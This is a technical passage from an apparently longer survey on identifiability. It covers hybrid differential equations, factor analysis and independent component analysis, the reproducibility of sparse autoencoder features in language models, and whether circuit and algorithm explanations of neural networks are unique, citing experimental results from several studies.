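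Like the purified curves of an additive model, $\beta$ depends on the distribution of the inputs. If the doses in the last example were spread between 1 and 2, the effect would still be $x^2$, but the coefficient would be 3.

The convention can also undo an adjustment for a confounder. In the previous section, each unit of a drug lowered blood pressure by 1, but sicker patients took more of it, so a regression on the dose alone had a slope of $+0.5$. Suppose the structured part contains only the dose, and the network receives both the dose and the severity of the illness. Even if training finds the true equation, $-X + 3B$, the projection regresses the severity term $3B$ on the dose and adds the resulting slope of 1.5 to the dose coefficient. The corrected coefficient is then $-1 + 1.5 = +0.5$, which again has the wrong sign. Including severity in the structured part gives the correct value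 of $-1$. An analyst who wants a causal coefficient therefore has to put the confounders in the structured part.

### The smallest correction to a differential equation

A similar convention exists for hybrid differential equations. *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting* (2020) splits the dynamics into a physical term and a learned term, making the learned term as small as possible. It proves that this split is unique under mild conditions and concludes that the method can recover the correct physical parameters.

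That conclusion holds only if the unknown part of the mechanism is the smallest possible correction. In the self-activating protein example, with $f(X) = 2X^2/(1 + X^2)$ and $d = 0.5$, if the data cover $X$ evenly between 0 and 3, the decay rate that minimises the average square of the learned function is about $-0.24$. A negative decay rate means growth, so the rule counts part of the production as negative decay. With data between 0 and 10, the decay rate would be 0.21. The rule makes more sense for a system such as a pendulum, where known laws explain most of the motion and the network only describes the rest.

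When the known terms enter linearly with unpenalised coefficients, the smallest correction is again an orthogonal projection. Richter and Kilbertus (2026) show in *OrthoReg* that this no longer holds when an algorithm also uses a lasso penalty to select the known terms from a library of candidates. The penalty shrinks the coefficients, as in ordinary regression, and the network then relearns part of what the shrinkage removed.

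In one example, the true rate of change is $\phi_1 + \phi_2$. Both terms are in the library, are orthogonal and have a mean square of 1. With a lasso penalty of 0.5 and a penalty of 1 on the squared size of the network's output, each term gets a coefficient of 0.5. The network contributes $0.25(\phi_1 + \phi_2)$, although the library alone could reproduce the true rate of change exactly.

OrthoReg instead penalises any overlap between the network and the library terms. In the example, a strong enough penalty removes the network's contribution and raises the coefficients to 0.75, which is still too small because the lasso shrinks them.

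Richter and Kilbertus tested OrthoReg on a simulated pendulum with three forces missing from the library. They scored the selected terms by F1, which is 1 if a method finds all the true library terms and no others. OrthoReg scored 0.93, compared with 0.61 when they penalised only the size of the network's output. In one test outside the training conditions, OrthoReg's error in the rates of change was over a hundred times smaller. But its error in predicting the pendulum's position and speed under the training conditions was about 12 times larger. The gains were smaller with very noisy data or when the missing forces resembled library terms.

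Selecting the right terms doesn't guarantee the right coefficients. One of the missing forces was $0.15\tanh(\dot\theta)$, where $\dot\theta$ is the pendulum's speed. For slow swings, this almost equals $0.15\,\dot\theta$, which the library can represent as negative friction. The projection therefore assigns the force to the library, which makes the estimated friction coefficient too low by nearly 0.15.

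### Networks small enough for the data

A smaller network may also limit the ambiguity. In *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling*, Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto (2026) treat the network's weights like any other parameters of the differential equation. They consider only networks that leave at least four observations per parameter. After fitting each one, they calculate confidence intervals for the weights and the mechanistic parameters from the Fisher information matrix. They then rank the networks by prediction error, complexity, and the maximum and median widths of the confidence intervals. Sometimes they also remove small, poorly determined weights and refit the rest.

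They compared this method with conventional training on four simulated systems. In an epidemic model whose transmission rate changed over time, they observed only the number of infected people. The conventional model had 34 parameters and fitted the epidemic curves to within 1.10% of their range, but its estimate of the transmission rate was off by 20.35%. The selected model had 8 parameters and an error of 0.16%.

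The choice of experiments also made a great difference to the selected model.

| Data | Widest confidence interval, relative to the estimate |
|---|---|
| One outbreak, 60 measurements | 1,757% |
| One outbreak observed for longer, 80 measurements | 474% |
| Two outbreaks with different starting numbers, 40 measurements each | 17% |

With the same total of 80 measurements, a second outbreak was far more useful than a longer record of the first.

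Network size doesn't fully explain the new method's advantage over conventional training. Even with the smaller network, conventional training recovered the epidemic's transmission rate less well. The two methods also used different optimisers, and the new method searched more widely for the best fit.

The method also evaluates the network by its weights, which Loman and Baker consider the wrong thing to evaluate. In a ReLU network, for instance, the weights can be rescaled without changing the function, so the information matrix is singular even if the data determine the function exactly. Poorly determined weights therefore don't prove that the function is poorly determined.

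Narrow intervals can also mislead, because they are calculated on the assumption that the chosen network can represent the true function. In the self-activation loop, a very small network might produce an S-shaped curve but not an S-shaped curve plus a straight line. The interval for $d$ would then be narrow, and the network would rank higher as a result, even though the data determine only $f(X) - dX$. The limit on the network's size would be acting as an identifying assumption, one that nobody chose for its biological plausibility.

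## Can hidden factors behind the data be recovered uniquely?

In a hybrid differential equation, the modeller decides what the variables stand for. A factor model describes many measurements using a smaller or sparser set of hidden factors, which people interpret only after fitting the model. A psychologist might call one factor "verbal ability", and a researcher studying a language model might call one "mentions of tennis". Such a name means little if another model without that factor fits the data equally well.

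### Rotating the factors

Factor analysis assumes that

$$x = Wz + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ is a list of one person's test scores, $z$ is a shorter list of hidden factors, and the entries of $W$, called loadings, give the effect of each factor on each score. Suppose that the factors are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the noise is normal with covariance matrix $\Psi$. Then $x$ is normal with mean zero and covariance $WW^\top + \Psi$. If $R$ is a rotation, $RR^\top$ is the identity matrix, so

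$$(WR)(WR)^\top = WRR^\top W^\top = WW^\top.$$

$W$ and $WR$ are therefore observationally equivalent for every rotation $R$.

Take six tests, three verbal and three mathematical. The table shows two sets of loadings that differ by a rotation of 45 degrees.

| Test | Original loadings | Rotated loadings |
|---|---|---|
| Each verbal test | (0.8, 0) | (0.57, −0.57) |
| Each mathematical test | (0, 0.8) | (0.57, 0.57) |

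The original loadings describe two separate abilities. The rotated loadings describe a general ability that raises all six scores and a leaning towards mathematics that raises three scores and lowers the other three. Both sets of loadings imply a covariance of 0.64 between two tests of the same kind and 0 between tests of different kinds.

Analysts often choose the rotation in which each test depends on as few factors as possible, which here gives the original loadings. This convention gives the wrong answer if the rotated loadings describe the mechanism. Even an experiment may not show which loadings are right. If a course raises only the verbal scores, it may have improved verbal ability, or improved general ability and weakened the leaning towards mathematics.

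### Independent factors that aren't normal

The rotation problem arises because the joint density of independent standard normal factors depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the axes leaves it unchanged. Other distributions of independent factors do change under some rotations. For example, two independent factors spread evenly between $-1$ and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond, whose coordinates are no longer independent. At the rightmost corner the second coordinate must be zero, but when the first coordinate is zero, the second can be anything from $-1.41$ to 1.41.

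Independent component analysis uses this to recover the factors. In its basic form, $x = As$, where the factors in $s$ are independent, there are as many measurements as factors, $A$ is invertible and there is no noise. Suppose that $x = A's'$ fits as well, with other independent factors $s'$. Then $s' = Bs$, where $B = A'^{-1}A$. A theorem of Darmois and Skitovich states that if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, any variable that appears in both is normal. If at most one of the original factors is normal, it follows that:

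1. Each non-normal factor appears in only one of the new factors.
2. No two of them appear in the same new factor, because $B$ is invertible.
3. If there is a normal factor, it must appear in the one new factor that is left. It can't appear in a second one as well, since the two would then be correlated.

Each new factor is therefore a multiple of one original factor, so the factors are identifiable up to order, scale and sign. If two of the original factors are normal, rotating those two can still produce different factors that fit the data equally well.

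### Nonlinear mixing

Now suppose that $x = g(s)$, where $g$ can be any smooth invertible function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence no longer determines the factors. The rotation problem returns in three steps:

1. Stretch the scale of each factor until its distribution is standard normal.
2. Rotate the factors.
3. Stretch the scales back to the original distributions.

The new factors are independent and have the same distributions as the old ones, but each is a blend of several old factors. A mixing function that reverses the three steps and then applies $g$ produces the same data from the new factors.

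With unrestricted mixing, we can't even test whether independent factors exist. For any two continuous measurements $x_1$ and $x_2$, we can define $z_1$ as the percentile of $x_1$, and $z_2$ as the percentile of $x_2$ among cases with the same $x_1$. These two factors are always independent, but $z_1$ is $x_1$ on a different scale, so it still contains whatever mixture of causes $x_1$ did.

An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns data into factors, and a decoder, which turns the factors back into data. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out that we can apply any invertible transformation after the encoder and its inverse before the decoder without changing the reconstruction error. One solution might therefore have separate factors for speech and music, while another blends them and reconstructs the data equally well.

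One remedy is an auxiliary variable, such as the time or place of each observation, that changes the factors' distributions without changing how they mix. As a linear example, suppose two independent normal factors both have variance 1 in the morning, but variances of 4 and 1 in the afternoon. Rotating them by 45 degrees leaves them independent in the morning but gives them a correlation of magnitude 0.6 in the afternoon, so only the original axes give independent factors at both times. Khemakhem and colleagues extended this idea to nonlinear mixing in 2020. If the factors are independent given the auxiliary variable and their distributions change with it in enough different ways, they are identifiable up to their order and a possibly nonlinear rescaling of each factor.

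Interventions can also separate factors. Joshi and colleagues describe an autoencoder trained on pairs of texts that differ in some unknown concepts. The concepts that vary are identifiable up to order and scale if the pairs are diverse enough. But if every change of sentiment in the data comes with a change of topic, the method can't separate the two.

The remaining option is to restrict the mixing function, for example by assuming that it is linear or that each factor affects only a few measurements. The data can contradict only some of these assumptions.

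| Assumption | Can the data contradict it? |
|---|---|
| The mixing is linear, and at most one factor is normal | Yes, if two or more of the recovered factors look normal |
| The mixing is linear, and the factors are independent | Usually, because most distributions have no linear unmixing that gives independent factors |
| The mixing is any invertible function, and the factors are independent | No |
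| The same linear mixing gives uncorrelated factors at several times | Not with two times, but usually with three or more |
| An intervention shifted only one of several normal factors | No, because some rotation always makes a single shift look like this |

An investigator therefore has to justify the form of the mixing, and what each intervention changed, from knowledge of the system.

### Sparse dictionaries

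A language model represents text as vectors of numbers called activations. Many researchers suspect that each vector is a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large collection, with one direction for each concept in the text. We can write this as $x = Dz$, where $x$ is the activation vector, the columns of the dictionary $D$ are the directions, and most entries of the code $z$ are zero. Researchers usually assume that there are more directions than entries in $x$. Infinitely many codes $z$ then satisfy the equation even if we know $D$, and we need sparsity to choose between them.

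The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than $2m$, each vector has at most one code with at most $m$ nonzero entries. The proof is the same as for the rank condition in regression. If a vector had two such codes, the dictionary would map their difference to zero, and since the difference has at most $2m$ nonzero entries, some set of at most $2m$ columns would be linearly dependent.

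For example, the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$ have a spark of 3. Codes with one nonzero entry are unique, but codes with two are not, since $(2, 1)$ is both twice the first direction plus the second and the first plus the third. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) points out that computing the spark is NP-hard, so checking this condition directly is impractical for a dictionary with thousands of columns.

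When $D$ is unknown too, the data must also contain enough different combinations of concepts. If trees always appeared next to pavements, a single direction could represent both. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves a uniqueness theorem for this case. The theorem assumes that every vector is exactly a combination of at most $K$ out of $M$ directions, that any $2K$ of the directions are far from linearly dependent, and that the data contain varied mixtures of every set of $K$ directions. Any dictionary that meets the same independence condition and reproduces every vector with the same $M$ and $K$ is then the same dictionary, possibly reordered. A dictionary that meets this condition cannot reproduce every vector with fewer than $K$ directions per vector, and one with fewer than $M$ directions in total needs at least $2K$ of them for some vectors.

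### Why trained autoencoders may not be unique

Researchers look for these directions with a sparse autoencoder, which learns $D$ and an encoder together by minimising the reconstruction error. In the common TopK version, the encoder multiplies the activations by a matrix and keeps only the $k$ largest results. A feature is a column of $D$ together with the rule for when it is active.

The uniqueness theorem assumes exact reconstruction, which trained autoencoders don't achieve. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained TopK autoencoders on the small language model GPT-2 that left about 11% of the variance unexplained. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, describe three more obstacles:

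- Most autoencoders allow only positive entries in the code, so they often learn pairs of nearly opposite directions. Two exactly opposite directions are linearly dependent, which reduces the spark to 2.
- Nothing in ordinary training ensures that the directions that occur together are distinct enough.
- An encoder with one matrix and a cut-off may be too simple to find the best sparse code, even for a known dictionary.

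They also prove that a stable dictionary isn't enough to determine the features uniquely. For some dictionaries, any continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data equally well but uses different features on some inputs. Their version allows negative entries, and they show that its codes are nearly identifiable if the directions that occur together in the data are close enough to perpendicular.

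Other guarantees need strong assumptions about the factors. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features are an optimal solution when almost every input contains just one of them and no two feature directions point partly the same way. It also finds that autoencoders don't recover the true features in general. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers the case where the number of features is unknown and exceeds the dimension. It assumes a limit on how many features each input can contain, and identifies the smallest set of features that explains the data.

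### Training the same autoencoder twice

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an autoencoder's features against. Nelson and colleagues therefore define an autoencoder as identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from order and sign. Researchers can test a version of this definition with finite data. If two runs find different features, they can't both have found the complete true set.

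Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features of the two autoencoders one to one so as to make the pairs as similar as possible, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

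For a small model, Pythia 160M, with about 32,000 features, two runs shared 42% of their features. In a set of nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, two runs shared 30%. The shared percentage fell as the number of features or the number active at once increased, and rose with longer training.

Many of the unmatched features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it accurately predicted when it would be active. The most similar feature in the other run responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. Plausible descriptions aren't strong evidence, though, since *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists autoencoders among the methods that find apparently interpretable features even in networks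 with random weights. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder divides up the activations in a useful way but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

### Too little data, poor training or non-identifiability?

Two training runs can produce different features even if the features are identifiable. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, separate the possible reasons in a theorem much like the general consistency theorem for estimators. An autoencoder trained on a random fraction of the data converges to the same features as one trained on all of it if four conditions hold: both have the same objective, the average loss converges uniformly, training finds a best solution, and all the best solutions have the same features, possibly in a different order.

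To measure the effect of the amount of data, they trained autoencoders on the activations for 5, 25 and 50 million tokens (words or parts of words) and compared their features with those of a reference trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of a shared feature. The results below are for the language model Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that applies its limit to a whole batch of inputs, and ReLU autoencoders use a lasso-type penalty instead of a fixed limit.

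| Tokens | BatchTopK features shared with reference | ReLU features shared with reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

By 25 million tokens, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference did, so low reconstruction error was poor evidence that they had found the same features.

Experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that more data wouldn't remove all the disagreement. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and counted how often each feature reappeared in the other runs, again requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. As they extended training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share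 fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

The unstable features were active less often, and removing them did little harm to reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions. Although their individual directions changed from run to run, together they spanned nearly the same lower-dimensional subspace each time. This resembles the rotation problem in factor analysis, where the data determine the space of the factors but not the axes within it.

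To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues generated data from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty were unrelated, while the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight directions. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark of this dictionary is at most 3, which is far too low to make codes with eight nonzero entries unique.

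The researchers could still partly recover the directions in the plane by looking at data points where only one unstable feature was active. The data therefore contained some information about these directions that ordinary training didn't use. The simulation also doesn't prove that every unstable feature in GPT-2 has the same origin.

The type of autoencoder mattered as well.

| Type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
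|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with lasso-type penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned cut-off for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The ReLU version is the most stable, but its features aren't necessarily the true ones. The penalty might favor the same arbitrary solution each time, as with ridge regression on the tablet data.

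### Do larger autoencoders find the same features?

Paulo and Belrose thought that autoencoders diverge as they grow. Peng and colleagues are more hopeful. They prove that an autoencoder too small to hold all the true features still recovers the most common ones, provided that true features exist and occur in sufficiently varied combinations, and that the autoencoder has the right number of active features. Larger autoencoders should therefore keep the features of smaller ones and add rarer ones.

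They tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors, using autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in an autoencoder with 4,096 features had a match in all five larger sizes. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, mostly gave no matches and never more than 15%.

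These results are compatible with the low shares that Paulo and Belrose found. Seventy per cent of 4,096 directions is about 2,900, only about 2% of the largest dictionary. A common core can persist while many of the rarer features depend on the random start. The theorem guarantees only a small core. If the frequency of the $i$th most common feature is proportional to $1/i^2$, the number of guaranteed features grows as the square root of the dictionary's size, although autoencoders recovered many more in simulations.

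Features that form a hierarchy are harder to pin down. Suppose that a "food" feature with direction $a_1$ is active whenever a "potatoes" feature with direction $a_2$ is. If their strengths are $z_1$ and $z_2$, then for any $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$z_1a_1 + z_2a_2 = (z_1 + \lambda z_2)\,a_1 + z_2\,(a_2 - \lambda a_1).$$

Both sides use two features, and each feature is active on the same texts as before. The data therefore don't determine the direction for potatoes, much as one can move an effect between a main effect and an interaction in an additive model. But Peng and colleagues prove that a large enough autoencoder can recover which texts each feature is active on.

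Medium-sized autoencoders can lose the broader feature. In one case, an autoencoder with 512 features had a feature that was active on nearly all words beginning with "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 features, the corresponding feature was active on all the "ah" words but only 24% to 39% of the others, because narrower features had replaced it there. With 131,072, a feature for all four groups returned. The loss also disappeared when the researchers let the smaller autoencoders use more features at once. Too strict a limit on the number of active features can therefore merge concepts, even though Gerasimov and colleagues found that stricter limits made TopK features more stable.

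### Agreement without true factors

This leaves open whether a language model has a true set of features. Joshi and colleagues argue that identifiability is useful even if no such set exists. We can study whether autoencoders of different designs, or entirely different methods, converge on equivalent descriptions of the same activations, which is easier than studying whether any of them has found the true features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) takes a related approach by working out what the best dictionaries must look like without assuming that sparse factors generated the data.

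On this view, the factors we can distinguish depend on what we can do to the system. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Agreement between methods that use only the same activations may reflect a shared preference for sparse answers. Agreement would be stronger evidence if the methods made different assumptions, or if the features also predicted the effects of new interventions.

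How much agreement we need depends on the purpose. For sorting texts into two classes with a linear rule, Joshi and colleagues require the factors only up to an invertible linear transformation and a shift, so rotating the factors doesn't affect the classification. Steering a model towards a concept may require only the subspace that represents it, whereas editing one piece of knowledge requires the individual factors. A reproducible subspace like the one in GPT-2 might therefore be enough for steering, if it corresponds to the intended concept, but changing one unstable feature could alter a different mixture of concepts after each training run.

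## Do explanations of a neural network's workings have a unique answer?

Features describe, at most, what a network represents. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability also want to know which algorithm the network runs to compute its answers and which parts carry out each step. We infer such an explanation from observations, so we can treat it as a parameter and ask whether it is identifiable.

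We can read every weight of a neural network, run it on any input and change any part of it, which nobody can do with a patient or a cell. But we want an explanation much shorter than the full list of weights, and many short explanations may fit the same network.

### Reading an algorithm from a network

Take a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has two hidden units,

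$$h_1 = a + b, \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1),$$

and its output is $h_1 - 2h_2$. We read any value above 0.5 as 1 and anything else as 0.

| Inputs $(a, b)$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first unit then computes OR and the second computes AND. But the last step can be read as either "OR and not AND" or "exactly one of OR and AND". These readings differ only when AND is true and OR is false, which never happens on a real input. The problem is the same as with the tablet, where the two doses never varied separately.

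An interchange intervention can separate the two readings. We run the network on one input, replace a unit's activation with the value it has on another input, and compare the new output with what each reading predicts for the same replacement. If we run the network on $(0, 0)$ but take $h_2$ from $(1, 1)$, the output is $0 - 2 = -2$, which we read as 0. "OR and not AND" correctly predicts 0, while "exactly one" predicts 1.

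Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such interventions for which the algorithm predicts the network's output. When we replace $h_2$, the accuracy over all 16 choices of the two inputs is 100% for the first reading and 94% for the second. An algorithm is causally aligned with a network if we can map its variables to parts of the network so that interventions on both have matching effects.

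Larger networks have many parts that may be irrelevant to a given behaviour, so researchers often look first for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour of the whole. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full network's. A researcher can find a circuit and then interpret it, or start with a candidate algorithm and search for a part of the network that aligns with it.

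### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested both strategies on networks small enough to check every candidate. In one XOR network, they found 85 circuits with no error. These had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 circuit-interpretation pairs in total. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 perfect mappings to the network that used no unnecessary neurons.

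The network and its weights stay fixed, so reordering hidden units can't explain these counts. Some of the differences may be trivial, though. The full network always has a circuit error of zero, so it counts as a perfect circuit alongside any smaller one. Two interpretations may also differ only on combinations of values that never occur, like the two readings above. The minimal mappings are stronger evidence because they have passed a causal test and contain nothing unnecessary.

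As layer width increased from 2 to 5, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the strategy that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the counts, presumably because an explanation then had to account for the function of more of the network's parts.

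Méloux and colleagues also found multiple circuits in a larger network trained on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. This matters because XOR has only four possible inputs, so reproducing it is a weak test, and richer data might have excluded most of the candidates. But an exhaustive search is impossible in a large network, and results for small multi-layer networks may not carry over to language models, which have a different structure.

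### Different circuits in the same language model

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for different circuits in GPT-2 that perform the same task. They treated the model's components as points in a graph, with an edge wherever one component takes another's output as input. The main task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". After finding one circuit, they searched for another and penalized the search for reusing the first circuit's edges.

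| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the network without the circuit's edges | 46.2% | 45.8% |

An answer counted as correct if the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The two circuits shared only 96 edges, while two random sets of the same sizes, drawn from the roughly 32,500 edges in the graph, would share about 46. When the researchers repeated the search to get 20 circuits, the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a circuit with three edges, and could still find good circuits after excluding any one of the three.

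It isn't clear that GPT-2 normally uses all these circuits. The network without A's edges still contains 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges, yet it fails at the task. Either B depends on the 96 edges it shares with A, or it works only when other edges are switched off. The search also has 32,500 edges to choose from, so some of the circuits' ability to do the task may come from the selection itself. Running the same search on a network with random weights would help to settle this.

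Two circuits with different edges may also perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by producing D after A B C D … A B C. The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted three circuits for each condition in each model.

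Circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger, but the models seem to use the same mechanism for both. Edges that appeared only in the circuits for one group of tokens also helped with the other groups. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most groups were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between rare and common tokens didn't disrupt the copying. Circuits from repeated extractions with equally common tokens also differed, so part of the variation came from the extraction method.

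To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these networks, removing components confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts, and the tests detected the difference each time. The tests could still have missed very small effects in the Pythia models, or differences within a component.

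They also found that a common way of scoring circuits hides the problem. Many studies keep all of a selected component's outgoing edges, not just those the search selected. This raised the apparent accuracy of some circuits by as much as 85 percentage points.

These results suggest that some of the ambiguity is harmless in the same sense as for hidden units and mixtures. If two circuits describe the same computation in different ways, a claim about that computation can be true under both, but a claim that an edge found in only one of them is essential can't be.

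### When any algorithm fits any network

In the XOR example, each variable of the algorithm corresponded to a single hidden unit. In larger networks, a variable may be spread over many units, so researchers use an alignment map, an invertible and usually linear function that expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. They then swap some of the new coordinates between two inputs and convert the result back into activations.

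Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with every network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activations exist that produce each possible output.
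4. The network has enough suitably ordered parts to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption means that the activations in each layer determine the input, and therefore the value of every variable in any algorithm. The third means that for any answer the algorithm gives after a swap, some set of activations makes the network give the same answer. A sufficiently complicated map can send each swapped combination to activations that produce the right output. The alignment then depends on calculations in the map that the network does not have to perform.

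The second and third assumptions can fail in real networks, though Sutter and colleagues argue that they hold approximately in practice. A perfect map might also exist without being learnable from data, so the team tried to train one. They tested an algorithm that first determines the order of the names, using sentences like the one about John and Mary. A flexible map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. For the 410-million-parameter model, the most flexible map was almost perfect throughout the model's training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

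The choice of map also affects claims about where a computation takes place. In a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike in the same way, linear maps aligned well in the first two layers and much worse in the third. With a nonlinear map, the difference between layers disappeared, so the linear result alone does not show that the intermediate results are available only in the early layers.

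Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the theorem, but it assumes that the network represents variables linearly. If it doesn't, a linear map may miss the right algorithm. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. In one of their experiments, a map had low accuracy on sentences with names that weren't in its training data. Testing on new kinds of input can therefore expose some maps that have memorised answers, but it doesn't guarantee that only one algorithm will pass.

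### Comparisons with randomised networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard software found brain activity related to the people's emotions, because the analysis tested many small regions without correcting for chance findings. In interpretability research, a randomly initialised network is the equivalent of the salmon. It has learned nothing, so a method that finds a learned mechanism in it must be wrong.

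The paper turns this into a statistical test. Let $T$ measure how well an explanation fits the trained network. We apply the same method to $B$ randomised copies and calculate

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least } T}{B + 1}.$$

If none of 20 copies does as well as the trained network, $\hat p$ is $1/21$, or just under 0.05.

One experiment used probes, simple classifiers that predict some property of a text from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model, predicted whether film reviews were positive much better than guessing. But no layer's probe did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Even a random network gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn which words are typical of positive reviews.

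For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only BERT's middle layers beat the randomised copies. A third experiment used a Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The initial word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation, and after passing through randomised layers they still explained about 38%. The trained layers did better than the randomised ones, and their advantage was clear by the end of the network. The model had therefore learned something about geography in those layers, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

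The right randomised network to compare against depends on the claim being tested. Randomising the whole network tests whether training matters, while keeping the word vectors and randomising the rest tests what the later layers add. Neither comparison shows that an explanation is unique. If a trained network has two mechanisms for the same task, an explanation based on either could easily score better on that network than on every randomised copy.

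### Why explanations fail to be unique

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates non-identifiability from three other reasons why an explanation can go wrong.

| Problem | What goes wrong | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The explanation varies with the sample, random seed or settings | More data, error bars, corrections for multiple tests |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | Reporting the remaining error, permitting other kinds |
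| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Different questions, or fewer permitted explanations |
| Mismatch with the claim | The measured quantity isn't what the claim is about | Comparisons with suitable randomised networks |

The accuracy of the sentiment probes, for example, measures whether someone can extract a review's sentiment from BERT's activations, not whether BERT computes it.

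To define non-identifiability precisely, the paper treats an explanation $e$ as a simplified model that should answer questions about the network. A question might be what the output would be if we set a certain unit to zero. The error of the explanation is

$$L(e) = E_q\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big],$$

where $q$ is a randomly chosen question and $D$ measures the difference between two answers. The explanation is identifiable if only one permitted $e$ minimises $L$, apart from differences that we have agreed to ignore. This corresponds to the unique maximum in the consistency theorem for estimators. If the questions are interchange interventions and $D$ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, then $1 - L(e)$ is the interchange intervention accuracy.

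An explanation may not be unique because the permitted explanations are too flexible for the evidence. The paper calls this underspecification. It mainly affects methods that predict something from a network's activations, such as probes and sparse autoencoders. The usual remedy is to permit fewer explanations, for example by limiting a probe's complexity. The unrestricted alignment maps of Sutter and colleagues have a similar problem, although their method uses interventions.

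Uniqueness can also fail because the network really contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the behaviour, which is called overdetermination. Suppose a network copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, into two units $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. If we switch off just one of the units, the output still equals $X$. The circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A, B\}$ therefore all have zero error.

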